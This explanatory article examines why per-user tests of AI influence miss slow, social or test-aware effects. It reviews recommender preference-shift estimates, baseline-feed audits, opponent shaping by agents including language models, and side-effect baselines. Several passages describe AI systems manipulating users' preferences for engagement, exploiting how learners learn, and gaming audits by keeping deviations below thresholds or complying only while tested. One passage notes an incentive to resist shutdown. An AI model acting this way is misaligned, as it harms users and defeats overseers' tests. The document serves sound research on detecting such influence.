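# Why per-user tests of AI influence can miss slow, social and population-wide effects

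## Influence and the references it is measured against

An AI system that learns from people can also change them. Suppose people consult an assistant about the news, and each week its answers move every user's opinion on a carbon tax slightly in one direction. No single answer is false or unusually persuasive, and no user notices anything. The usual way to detect this is a per-user test, which compares the path of one user's opinion over time, or the average path over users treated as independent, with a reference path. These tests can miss influence that is slow, spreads from one person to another, reaches the people used as the comparison, or changes when somebody tests for it.

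*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how ordinary training can favour shifting users' preferences, even if nobody plans it. If a recommender system is rewarded for clicks over a long period, it can get more reward by changing what users like than by serving what they like now. In the paper's toy model, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first dislikes them. The first exposure scores minus 100 by Bob's current standards, but it also converts him, and he rates each later exposure at plus 100. The total therefore returns to zero at the second step and is positive from the third. The example proves that such an incentive can exist, but it doesn't measure anything about deployed products.

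### Relative to what

People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to AI. A user whose view of the carbon tax has shifted since January may have read a book, lost a job, or followed a national shift in opinion. To claim that the assistant influenced her, one has to specify the path she would otherwise have taken. Carroll and colleagues ask "relative to what?" and use a hypothetical policy that always does nothing as the reference. By their definition, a system influences a person if the paths the person might follow, or the probabilities of those paths, differ from those under that policy.

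That definition covers more than shifts in the average. An assistant that pushed half its users left and the other half right would influence all of them without changing the average. The definition also doesn't assume that influence is harmful. Tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change people, and the path someone would have taken alone may be a bad one.

The two references that matter here both concern a co-learner, meaning a person or program whose preferences, beliefs or policy change through interaction with the system under study.

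- The natural-drift baseline is the path the co-learner would take without the system's influence.
- The fixed-policy baseline is the path the co-learner would take facing a policy that does not respond to the co-learner's learning.

A fixed policy can give different answers to different questions, but it always uses the same rule to turn a question into an answer, regardless of what the user has come to believe.

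The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion about whether a product influences its users. Suppose an assistant has the same slant for everyone and never adjusts it. It influences its users when compared with natural drift, but the difference is zero when it is compared with a fixed policy with the same slant, because the assistant is that fixed policy. Natural drift is therefore suited to testing whether the system changes people at all, and the fixed policy to testing whether it changes them by tracking how they change.

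Neither path is easy to observe. Without the assistant, the user might have gone to a search engine, a relative or another company's assistant, and each would give a different "natural" drift. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argue that developers should be more careful about influence where defining it is especially hard. The fixed-policy baseline is also difficult to use because somebody has to choose the policy.

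### Commitment and shaping

The second reference depends on a distinction from game theory between two ways to affect a learner. One is to commit to a fixed behaviour and let the learner adapt to it. The other is shaping, where behaviour is chosen or selected because of how it changes what the co-learner becomes. In its usual form, shaping responds to how the other side learns.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a small game that clearly shows the gap between the two. In each of many rounds, an optimizer picks Top or Bottom and a learner picks Left, Middle or Right. The learner nearly always picks the option that would have earned it the most so far. In each cell below, the optimizer's payoff comes first.

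| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the optimizer commits to one strategy, possibly a random mix, and repeats it every round. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, Middle becomes the learner's best choice and the optimizer loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, the optimizer averages at most 0, whichever column the learner chooses. The best fixed commitment is therefore worth 0 a round, a figure game theorists call the Stackelberg value.

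The optimizer can instead play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, which earns it a small amount each round, and the optimizer gets 0. Middle would have lost the learner 1 a round. After the switch, Left starts to lose, and its total soon falls below that of Right, which has stayed at 0. Middle is now the best reply, but it needs the entire second half to make up its earlier losses. Right therefore has the best total, so the learner plays it, and the optimizer gets 2 a round. Over the whole game, the optimizer averages about 1 a round, compared with 0 for the best commitment.

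In this example, a half-and-half random mix of Top and Bottom is a best commitment, and the winning plan also uses the two moves equally often. Only the order differs, so a tally of the optimizer's moves would not tell the two strategies apart. The optimizer also never reacts to the learner. It fixes the switch in advance, relying on knowledge of how such a learner learns, so shaping does not require watching a particular person.

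Looking back, the learner could not have earned noticeably more by sticking to any single option, which is what "no-regret" means in this literature. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) explains that this guarantee offers little protection because it compares the learner with one fixed action against the same sequence of payoffs, which the optimizer chose. A user who judges each answer by views that earlier answers helped to form seems to be in a similar position.

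In most work on shaping, the shaper can react to its co-player. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained a program called Shaper that keeps a memory of how its co-player has changed from one episode of play to the next. Its co-players were naive learners, programs that improve their own results without accounting for how the other player may be steering their learning. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can exploit any predictable habit. Shaper averaged 0.9 per step in this game, out of a possible 1, while a fixed rule averaged 0.0.

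In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other and both do badly if both betray, the same study gives these average payoffs per step:

| Who faces the naive learner | Its own payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| A fixed rule | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 |

The harm attributed to Shaper depends on which row is used as the reference. The co-player earns 0.8 points a step less with Shaper than in a pair of naive learners, and 1.5 less than with the fixed rule. The fixed rule is not a neutral reference either. It could react to the previous move, and it came from a method that Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) devised in *The Good Shepherd* to select fixed behaviour for its effect on learners. A commitment can therefore itself be a product of shaping.

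Khan and colleagues also used a fixed reference to help distinguish shaping from skill. In a grid game where two players race for coins, a well-trained player could stop a beginner from learning anything by reaching every coin first, and this skill would have looked like shaping. They therefore added a comparison in which the beginner learned against a trained player whose policy no longer changed.

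Deng and colleagues prove a limit on what shaping can gain. Over a long game, the optimizer cannot do appreciably better per round than the best commitment if one side's gain is the other's loss, or if a no-regret learner has only two options. The same limit holds if the learner meets a stricter standard, under which it would not have gained by replacing any one of its options with another in just the rounds where it used that option. Shaper's 0.9 in matching pennies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, does not contradict the proof, because the proof covers learners with a no-regret guarantee and the naive learners in the experiment used a standard training method without one.

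Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also show that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal steering plan in every game, even when the optimizer knows exactly how the learner updates. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't rule out finding plans that are profitable but far from optimal. The switch from Top to Bottom is one such plan, and it can be written in one line.

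Shaping also works between language models, at least small ones in simple games. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained copies of one two-billion-parameter model against each other. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended at 1.00 point each. When one was a shaper, it scored 3.96 and its opponent scored 0.10. Giving one model a fuller summary of past play, without training it to shape, did not produce the effect. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they trust each other, shaping helped both players, raising each one's score from 1.30 to 3.96.

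These results are all proofs or simulations with artificial learners, and a person's opinion is not a running total of payoffs. But their structure plausibly carries over to people. The learner has a stored state that changes a little each round, and its later behaviour depends on that state. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that slight changes in each round can accumulate through this state.

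### Noise, false alarms and power

In statistical terms, each user has two potential outcomes, the opinion she will hold on a given date with the assistant and the opinion she would hold on that date under the reference. The assistant's effect on her is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, so the accuracy of every per-user test depends on how well it estimates the missing one, either from people who did not use the assistant or from a forecast based on her own past.

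The running example uses invented numbers and measures each opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the assistant, a user's opinion changes each week by an independent random amount, as likely up as down, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, the opinion moves less than 2 points in either direction in about two weeks out of three. The assistant adds 0.1 points a week, always in the same direction, and in the simplest version nothing reverses these pushes. Real opinions may well drift back towards an old level, and survey answers vary even when the underlying opinion does not.

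The natural weekly changes are noise, meaning variation that would occur without any influence. In a single week, this noise is much larger than the assistant's push, so an analyst who sees a user move by 1.5 points cannot tell whether the assistant contributed. She needs a threshold for how large a deviation must be before she reports influence. Wherever she sets it, she may report influence when there was none, or miss a real effect.

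A false alarm is a report of influence where there was none. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an influence of a given size when one exists. Raising the threshold for reporting an influence reduces both false alarms and power. Many researchers accept a false alarm in 5% of cases and aim for power of 80%. With a fixed threshold, more data can improve both, because independent fluctuations tend to cancel out in an average while a steady influence does not. But if the test is repeated every week, each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

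A test's statistical power depends on the size of the effect. A test that is nearly certain to detect a 10-point effect may have little chance of detecting a 0.1-point effect, so if it finds nothing, it has ruled out the larger effect but not the smaller one.

### Four assumptions

If a company runs a per-user test on the assistant and finds no deviation from the reference, it has to make four assumptions to conclude that the assistant does not influence people.

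1. The horizon is long enough for an influence of the size that matters to stand out from the noise. This fails when the test covers a few weeks, or starts afresh every week, while the push goes on for years.
2. Users do not affect one another. This fails when a user whom the assistant has moved goes on to persuade a friend, because the test then files the friend's change under natural drift or under the friend's own use of the assistant.
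3. The reference is untouched by the influence. This fails when people who never open the assistant read articles written with its help, so that both paths shift together and the gap between them shrinks.
4. The influencer does not respond to the test. This fails when the system, or the company that trains it, learns where the threshold lies and keeps every measured deviation just below it.

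## How per-user influence tests work

Published tests of influence differ in the evidence they use and in what they compare it against. Some estimate what a person comes to prefer, some examine only the content a platform shows her, and some measure how well a learning program does in a game.

### Natural drift

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the natural-drift comparison an exact form. At each step a person is in some cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Her path is the sequence of these states over a chosen period. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over her possible paths under the do-nothing policy, written here as π₀. The name mentions reward because each state determines how she would score, or reward, an action. A policy π influences her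 if

P(path | π) ≠ P(path | π₀).

This definition sets no minimum size or speed for influence. In the carbon-tax example, a push of 0.1 points a week counts as influence from the first week, because it slightly changes the probabilities of the paths a user might follow. But a tester observes only one path per person and has to estimate both distributions. She also needs a measure of how far apart they are, because almost any product people use changes some probability a little.

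Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already built a test like this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Before a company deploys a new recommender, the test estimates how it would change users' preferences. The tester needs the new recommender, records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users chose, and a choice model, which is an assumed formula linking preferences to choices. The test has four steps.

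1. Train a user model on the records. Given a user's history, it estimates her current preferences, and the choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick next. Nobody observes the preferences themselves, so training corrects the model only when it predicts the wrong choice.
2. Simulate the new recommender. The user model starts from a real user's history, receives a list of items from the new recommender and picks one. That pick joins the history, and the process repeats. Many runs give a distribution of the preferences she might develop.
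3. Simulate natural drift in the same way, but with a recommender that selects items at random.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of preferences.

Carroll and colleagues would ideally define natural drift as the way a person's preferences would change if she could see and digest all the available content and freely decide how her preferences develop. Since no one can do this, they use the random recommender as a compromise. Random selection removes the recommender's control over what she sees, but it still draws on the platform's stock of content, which may itself have shifted.

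In the distance formula, xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and nₜ is the preferences she would have had under natural drift. All three are lists of numbers, and multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the value, or engagement, that the item has for someone with those preferences. The distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ],

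where E denotes an average over the possible runs. The formula scores the same items twice, once by the preferences the user has acquired and once by those she would otherwise have had, and then adds up the differences. A large D means that she enjoys what she is getting mainly because she has changed.

Suppose preferences and items lie on a single scale and two users would naturally have stayed at 0. A recommender moves one to 1 and shows her an item at 1, so her D is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1. It moves the other to −1 and shows him an item at −1, so his D is also 1. Their average preference is still 0, so D can detect polarisation that a simple average would miss.

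It also misses some changes. If a recommender changes a preference and then shows nothing related to it, the two scores are equal and D is zero. D can even be negative, as in an example from the 2024 paper. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that pushes him into it changes him a great deal. But Derek would have rated a poet's life highly without the assistant's influence and now rates it badly, so D would be lower than if the assistant had left him alone.

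Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that judging a system by natural preferences can still reward influence. They also consider a stricter rule that excludes influence by requiring preferences to evolve exactly as they would without the system. In most of their examples, though, the best policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

The 2022 test has no pass mark. Designers should investigate a recommender further if its D is large compared with that of its alternatives. A large D does not prove harm, because the tester has not listed every harmless change.

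### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because with real people they couldn't have checked the estimated preferences against the true ones. The simulated users followed an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences and lean towards ones that will be easy to satisfy. The dataset had 10,000 records of 10 steps each. The researchers used 7,500 to train the user model and 2,500 to check it. They also made users more predictable when they held certain preferences, so that a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether the test detects manipulation when manipulation raises engagement, but not how often manipulation does so in practice.

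The table compares a myopic recommender, which optimises only for immediate engagement, with one trained to maximise engagement over the whole run. Each figure averages 1,000 simulated runs. The penalised versions also received reward when their content scored well by users' initial preferences and by their natural-drift preferences. D is the initial-preference score minus the natural-drift score.

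| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by natural-drift preferences | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by about 31% over the myopic system, but users who had drifted naturally would have rated the same content below zero. The penalty cut the long-horizon system's D by more than 90%. It also cut engagement by about 30%, to below that of the unpenalised myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would probably matter to a company paid by the click.

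Users of the random recommender drifted in the opposite direction from users of the unpenalised systems. Measuring against users' starting preferences would therefore have understated the effect, giving the long-horizon system a D of 7.57 instead of 8.58.

These figures rely on exact knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no company would have about its customers. When the researchers evaluated the same two long-horizon systems with the learned user model, D fell from 8.58 to 3.53 for the unpenalised system and rose from 0.71 to 1.54 for the penalised one. The unpenalised system still scored higher, but the gap shrank from 7.87 to 1.99. The version of the test that someone could run in practice therefore missed more than half of the largest effect, even though that effect was far bigger than the small weekly push in the carbon-tax example.

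The experiment is best read as an early proof of concept. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still listed work with real human data as future research.

### Baseline-feed audits

An auditor can also test only the content, without measuring its effect on the person. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose comparing the feed a platform selects for a user with the baseline feed she would see without that selection. On Twitter, for example, the baseline could be posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. They want to avoid a single legal standard of acceptable content, which they expect US courts to strike down on free-speech grounds.

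The audit divides content into two pools. The baseline pool holds what the user has agreed to see, such as posts from friends and pages she follows. The injected pool holds what the platform may add, such as advertisements and suggested posts. The platform's algorithm builds its feed from both pools, while the default baseline algorithm picks at random from the baseline pool alone.

The auditor needs a set of user profiles, which can be invented. She must be able to run both algorithms, but she doesn't need to see their code. She also chooses a family of statistical models to describe the content, and a maximum false alarm rate, α, for each profile. For each profile, she does the following.

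1. She runs both algorithms, which gives her two feeds of m items each, and shuffles them so that she does not know which is which.
2. She fits a statistical model to each feed. This produces two sets of r estimated parameters, a and b, which might describe the average slant of the articles and how widely it varies.
3. She computes (a − b)ᵀ I (a − b). This is the squared gap between the estimates, weighted by the Fisher information I, which measures how precisely a feed of that kind pins the parameters down. She does this twice, taking I from each feed in turn.
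4. She compares both results with the threshold (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − α), where χ²ᵣ(1 − α) is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α.

The platform fails if either result exceeds the threshold for any profile. Otherwise it passes.

A simplified example shows how large a difference can pass the audit. Suppose the auditor scores articles on the carbon tax for slant, the scores in both feeds have a known standard deviation of 1, and average slant is the only parameter. Cen and colleagues' simulations use 30 items per feed and an α of 1%. With those values, the platform fails only if the two feeds' average slants differ by more than 0.67. If its algorithm shifts the true average by 0.3, the audit detects the shift about 8% of the time.

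Adding profiles helps less than it could, because the audit examines each one separately and cannot use the fact that they all lean the same way. If the auditor tests 100 profiles and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%, she has to raise the permitted gap for each profile to about 1.0. If every profile has the same shift of 0.3, the chance that at least one fails is about 27%. If she averaged the 100 gaps instead, she would be nearly certain to find the shift, because 0.3 would be more than 11 times the standard error of the average.

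### What passing the audit guarantees

The guarantee relies on decision robustness, which Cen and Shah (2021) developed in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* to test whether a platform treats two users alike when they differ only in a trait such as sexual orientation. In the 2023 audit, the baseline feed takes the place of the second user's feed.

Suppose two identical people face the same decisions, such as how to vote or where to eat, but one sees the platform's feed and the other sees the baseline feed. In this model the platform can affect their decisions only through the feed. So if nobody can tell from the feeds that they come from different sources, nobody can tell from the decisions either. This holds for any decision and any user, however impressionable, and the auditor never has to observe anyone's behaviour.

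Passing the test means only that the auditor could not show, with the confidence she required, that the feeds differ. The feeds may still differ, because the cap α limits false alarms but not missed effects. Cen and colleagues' proof of the cap applies only in the limit of very long feeds. In that limit, their test with a single parameter is also the most powerful unbiased test, where "unbiased" means at least as likely to report a difference when there is one as when there is none. With several parameters, they cannot guarantee that it is the most powerful.

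Cen and colleagues also show that under some conditions a platform can pass the audit without losing revenue. Varied content makes two feeds harder to tell apart, so the platform can pass by adding variety that does not affect what it earns. They welcome this as an incentive to show people more diverse material. But the added variety also lets a platform move the average of a feed further from the baseline without failing, which is a drawback if the average is what changes people's minds.

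The audit also treats the items in a feed as independent draws and looks at only one moment. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that this excludes violations that build up over time. An auditor would have to repeat the test endlessly, and an uncooperative platform could comply during tests and stop complying afterward. They propose an audit that follows many users over a set period and allows each item to depend on the one before it. For each user, the auditor measures the distance between the processes that generate the platform's feed and a reference feed. She then tests whether the sum of these distances is below one limit or above a second, higher limit.

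The earlier audits protect the most gullible imaginable user. Huleihel and Refael also object to this, because a test that strict would raise too many false alarms and leave people no room to change their opinions gradually. They prefer to average over users, but the average can hide a strong influence on a few people, and a test that tolerates gradual change does so whether the change is natural or induced. Their test measures feeds too, so they have to infer any effect on beliefs.

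### Fixed-policy comparisons

Experiments with artificial learners avoid much of this guesswork because researchers can restart the same kind of learner against different opponents and measure the outcome directly. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper over many trials. In each trial, its co-player updated after every episode of play, while Shaper updated its parameters only at the end of the trial. After training, the researchers froze those parameters and tested Shaper on new learners. Shaper still differed from the fixed-policy baseline because it used its memory of earlier episodes.

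The experiments included two controls. One paired two naive learners and let both keep learning. The other was the frozen opponent described earlier, a player taken from a fully trained pair of naive learners. The table gives the new learner's average payoff per episode in two of the games. In the coin game, a player gains 1 for any coin she takes and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of her colour. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect tokens that determine how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. The last row is for the fixed, memoryless rule from Balaguer and colleagues' method.

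| Who faces the new learner | Learner's payoff, coin game | Learner's payoff, grid prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner, still learning | 0.26 | 5.56 |
| Trained player with a frozen policy | −0.3 | 6.96 |
| Shaper | −3.35 | 21.49 |
| Fixed rule selected for its effect on learners | −4.17 | 24.35 |

Compared with the frozen player, Shaper lowered the learner's score by about 3 points an episode in the coin game and raised it by more than 14 in the grid prisoner's dilemma. A comparison with a fixed policy can reveal a large effect in either direction, but someone still has to judge whether the effect is welcome.

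As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the result depends on which fixed policy is the reference. If the tester used the rule in the last row as the reference for the coin game, Shaper would appear to help the learner by 0.82 points an episode. That rule has no memory, but Khan and colleagues found that the positions of the players and coins often reveal what has just happened, so it can still punish and reward.

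Another control changes the shaper itself. Khan and colleagues erased Shaper's memory between episodes so that it could not follow the co-player's learning from one to the next. In matching pennies with episodes of 2 rounds, its average payoff fell from 0.5 to 0.0. With episodes of 100 rounds it stayed at 0.5, because Shaper could get the information it needed within a single episode. If the same holds for chatbots, deleting an assistant's saved memories would not reliably test whether it adapts to a user's changing views, since it might pick up enough from a long conversation.

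Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this design to language models in 2025. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive model updated between episodes, and the shaper received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in the trial. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, they used matching pennies and Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve but a crash is the worst result for both. In matching pennies, the shaper averaged 0.99 a round and its opponent −0.99, compared with roughly 0 each for two naive learners. In Chicken, the shaper averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01, compared with 2.00 each for naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper did equally well against opponents that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

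The controls were pairs of naive learners and a model that received extra information about past play but no training in shaping. Neither control was a fixed policy, which might have done as well as the shaper in Chicken. A learner's best response to a player that never swerves is to swerve, and the shaper sharply reduced its own swerving early in training. A comparison with a fixed policy might therefore have shown no effect. The result in matching pennies is harder to explain this way, because no fixed mix of heads and tails earns more than 0 against an opponent that has learned the best reply. The shaper's payoff of 0.99 suggests that it was exploiting how its opponent learned.

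In all these experiments, the researchers knew which player was the shaper because they had built it. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Garcia Segura and colleagues propose a test that an outsider could use to recognise shaping from a record of play. Counting moves would not be enough, as the game of Deng and colleagues showed. The test would also have to estimate how the learner would have developed against some other policy. Laboratory researchers can find this out by starting a new learner, but nobody can do that with a person.

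### Where the four assumptions enter

The definition of influence in the 2024 paper can cover any length of time, since a path can be as long as one likes. The restriction to short periods comes from the tests that apply such definitions.

| Assumption | Natural drift with a learned user model | Baseline-feed audit | Fixed-policy experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon is long enough | Made: 10 steps in the simulation | Made: one feed at one moment | Made: the learner's updates within a trial |
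| Users do not affect one another | Made: each user is simulated alone | Made: each profile is tested alone | Holds by design: there is one learner and one opponent |
| The reference is untouched | Made: the records come from users of earlier recommenders | Made: other users write much of the baseline pool | Holds by design: a new learner meets a frozen policy |
| The influencer does not respond to the test | Made, and under strain when the penalty trains the system on the test's own measure | Made: the platform can run the audit on itself | Holds in these experiments: the shaper earns nothing by looking harmless |

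Training a system on the same measure used to evaluate it can lead the system to exploit errors in that measure. Carroll and colleagues' simulation gives some reason to think this need not happen. For a penalised system trained entirely on the learned user model, the model's estimate of D was 1.37 and the true value was 1.05, so the system was slightly safer than it appeared. However, this was one simulated environment, with a choice model that matched the one the users actually followed.

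Cen and colleagues point out that, in a baseline-feed audit, a platform can check with certainty whether its algorithm passes for a given set of profiles. They mention this as a help to platforms that want to comply, but a platform that wanted to influence its users as much as the rules allowed could use the same check to find that limit.

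## Small effects and references that reset

In the carbon-tax example, the assistant's weekly pushes of 0.1 points add up to 0.1T points after T weeks. The natural changes, with a standard deviation of 2 points a week, partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only 2√T points. If the pushes last, their total eventually exceeds this noise. How soon an analyst can detect them depends on how many people she follows and whether her reference stays fixed.

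### One user or many

Suppose she follows one user and somehow knows that this user's opinion has no natural trend. She looks only for movement in the direction of the push and accepts a false alarm in 5% of cases, which puts her threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the push has to be another 0.842 standard deviations larger, or 2.487 in all:

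0.1T = 2.487 × 2√T.

The solution is about 2,470 weeks, or 47 years. By then the push would have added 247 points to an opinion on a 100-point scale, so no test of a single user could reach the target.

Now suppose she compares n users of the assistant with n people whom it has not influenced in any way. Each group's average change has a variance of 4T/n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(8T/n). The push has to be 2.487 times as large as this, which gives

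n ≈ 4,950 / T.

| Length of test | Total push | Standard deviation of one user's natural drift | Chance of detecting the push in one user | Users needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.1 | 2.0 | 6% | 4,950 |
| 12 weeks | 1.2 | 6.9 | 7% | 410 |
| 52 weeks | 5.2 | 14.4 | 10% | 96 |
| 260 weeks | 26 | 32.2 | 20% | 20 |

A single-user test therefore misses an effect that is merely slow, but a long test that pools many users can still detect it. With a control group, the pooled test also doesn't require knowing the natural trend, because a national shift in opinion moves both groups alike. But pooling works only if the AI pushes users in the same direction, since opposite pushes cancel in the average however many users the test includes.

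Survey error greatly increases the number of people a short test needs. Suppose each answer misses the true opinion by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the analyst surveys everyone at the start and the end. The one-week test then needs about 66,800 people per group instead of 4,950. The one-year test needs only 118 instead of 96, because the push grows over the year while the error stays the same size.

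A large platform could find 66,800 people, but the measured difference would then be 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, which most managers would reasonably call negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on what happens over the following years, which a one-week test cannot measure.

### References that follow the user

The calculations so far measure change from a fixed starting date. An analyst might instead compare each user's opinion this week with that user's average over the previous W weeks. This is convenient because old data drop out of the comparison, along with the effects of old news events and survey changes.

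Suppose an opinion rises by a steady d points a week. Its value k weeks ago was then dk points below its present value. The reference is the average of the previous W weeks, so the gap between the opinion and its reference is the average of dk for k from 1 to W, which is d(W + 1)/2. Once the window is full, this gap stays the same however long the rise continues. With a 12-week window and a push of 0.1 points a week, it stays at 0.65 points, while the total change reaches 26 points in five years. Lengthening the window to a year raises the gap only to 2.65 points.

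For a single user, natural drift gives this gap a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, far more than the 0.65 points. An analyst who compared groups would need about 530 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the push, and waiting would not reduce that number. If she also ignored any gap below 1 point as too small to matter, she would not report the push however many users she had. If she instead measured from a fixed starting date, she would need only 20 people per group after five years.

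Ordinary product testing can have the same effect. A company usually tests a change against its current product. If the change does well, it becomes part of the product and so part of the reference for the next test. A hundred launches that each moved opinion by 0.1 points could all look harmless but together move it by 10 points. A holdout, a group that the company deliberately keeps off a system or feature, prevents this by keeping the old reference available for comparison.

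### Baselines from research on side effects

Researchers in AI safety met this choice of reference in a different problem, which is how to stop a program from causing needless damage while it performs a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the program's reward at each step, so that it receives

reward − β · d(s, s′).

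Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In their preferred version, d is how much harder it is to reach a state from s than from s′, averaged over all possible states.

They compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the program began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the program had done nothing from the beginning.
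- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the program had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

For a user of the assistant, with each step lasting a week, they become the following.

| Baseline | Reference for her opinion today | Measured deviation after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Her opinion when she signed up | 26 points, plus or minus her natural drift |
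| Inaction | The opinion she would hold if she had never used the assistant | 26 points |
| Stepwise inaction | The opinion she would hold if she had used it until last week and then stopped | 0.1 points |

The inaction baseline corresponds to natural drift. The stepwise baseline resets every week, because it treats everything the assistant has already done as given.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a reference that resets partly because comparing against the starting state can lead a program to block changes it didn't cause. They tested the baselines in small grid worlds, one of which has a dish of sushi moving along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. With their preferred measure and the starting-state baseline, the program takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty for the irreversible change of the sushi being eaten, although its task has nothing to do with sushi. An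 assistant with such a penalty would have an incentive to stop a user from changing her mind after reading a book.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive but can create another. In a second grid world, the program receives a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the program, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the program therefore puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. A tutoring program with the same kind of penalty might score better by making a student forget the lesson after she passed the exam.

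The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by penalising each change only once, when the program makes it. After the program takes the vase off the belt, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the program gains nothing by putting it back.

### Delayed effects

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If a program puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the end of that step, so there is nothing to penalise. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the program had done nothing at that step, so the baseline already includes the damage.

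Inaction rollouts are meant to correct this. The designer simulates what would happen from the actual state and from the baseline state if the program did nothing more, then compares the two futures. In the first, the vase breaks a few steps later, and in the second, it never goes on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving distant steps less weight. An earlier method by Turner and colleagues compares the two futures at a single later step, so it misses whatever happens after that step.

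The simulated future also depends on what the program does in it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that if the simulated program does nothing after its current action, it can jump but can't plan its landing. They suggest simulating its current policy instead. Similarly, if an assistant's answer this week changes nothing by itself but makes the user more receptive to next week's answer, a simulation in which the assistant stops answering would show no effect.

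Even with rollouts, a stepwise baseline can leave a program with no reason to prevent damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of a program that has to leave a house to go to a shop. When it opens the front door, the rollout predicts that the wind will knock over a vase, and the program incurs the penalty. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the baseline now includes a broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase but not reduce the penalty, so the program leaves the door open. The inaction baseline still includes an intact vase, which gives the program a reason to close the door.

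Closing the door is also offsetting, since it undoes an earlier action, but here it is desirable. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect being undone is part of the task. They recommend the inaction baseline, together with a reward for every state in which the task remains done, so that the program loses reward if it undoes its own work. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections: many tasks have no clear end state, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh harm that follows the task, and the program would have an incentive to resist shutdown to keep collecting the reward. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

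The inaction baseline can lead to offsetting only when a program's reward depends on the measurement. Someone who only wants to measure influence can therefore use it without that drawback, but still has to estimate it, usually with a control group.

### What a sum of small deviations can recover

Small steps alone do not make a stepwise baseline miss slow influence. If every push changed the user's opinion at once and the analyst could measure it exactly, 260 weekly deviations of 0.1 would add up to the full 26 points. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a related measure that penalises each step for the change it makes in the distance from a baseline. Adding up these changes cancels the intermediate distances, so apart from a discount for time, the total depends only on how far the final state is from its baseline. But a program can recover part of the penalty by moving back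 towards the baseline, which restores the incentive to offset its earlier effects.

Thresholds are one reason analysts miss the total in practice. If the analyst records every deviation below half a point as zero, her five-year total is also zero.

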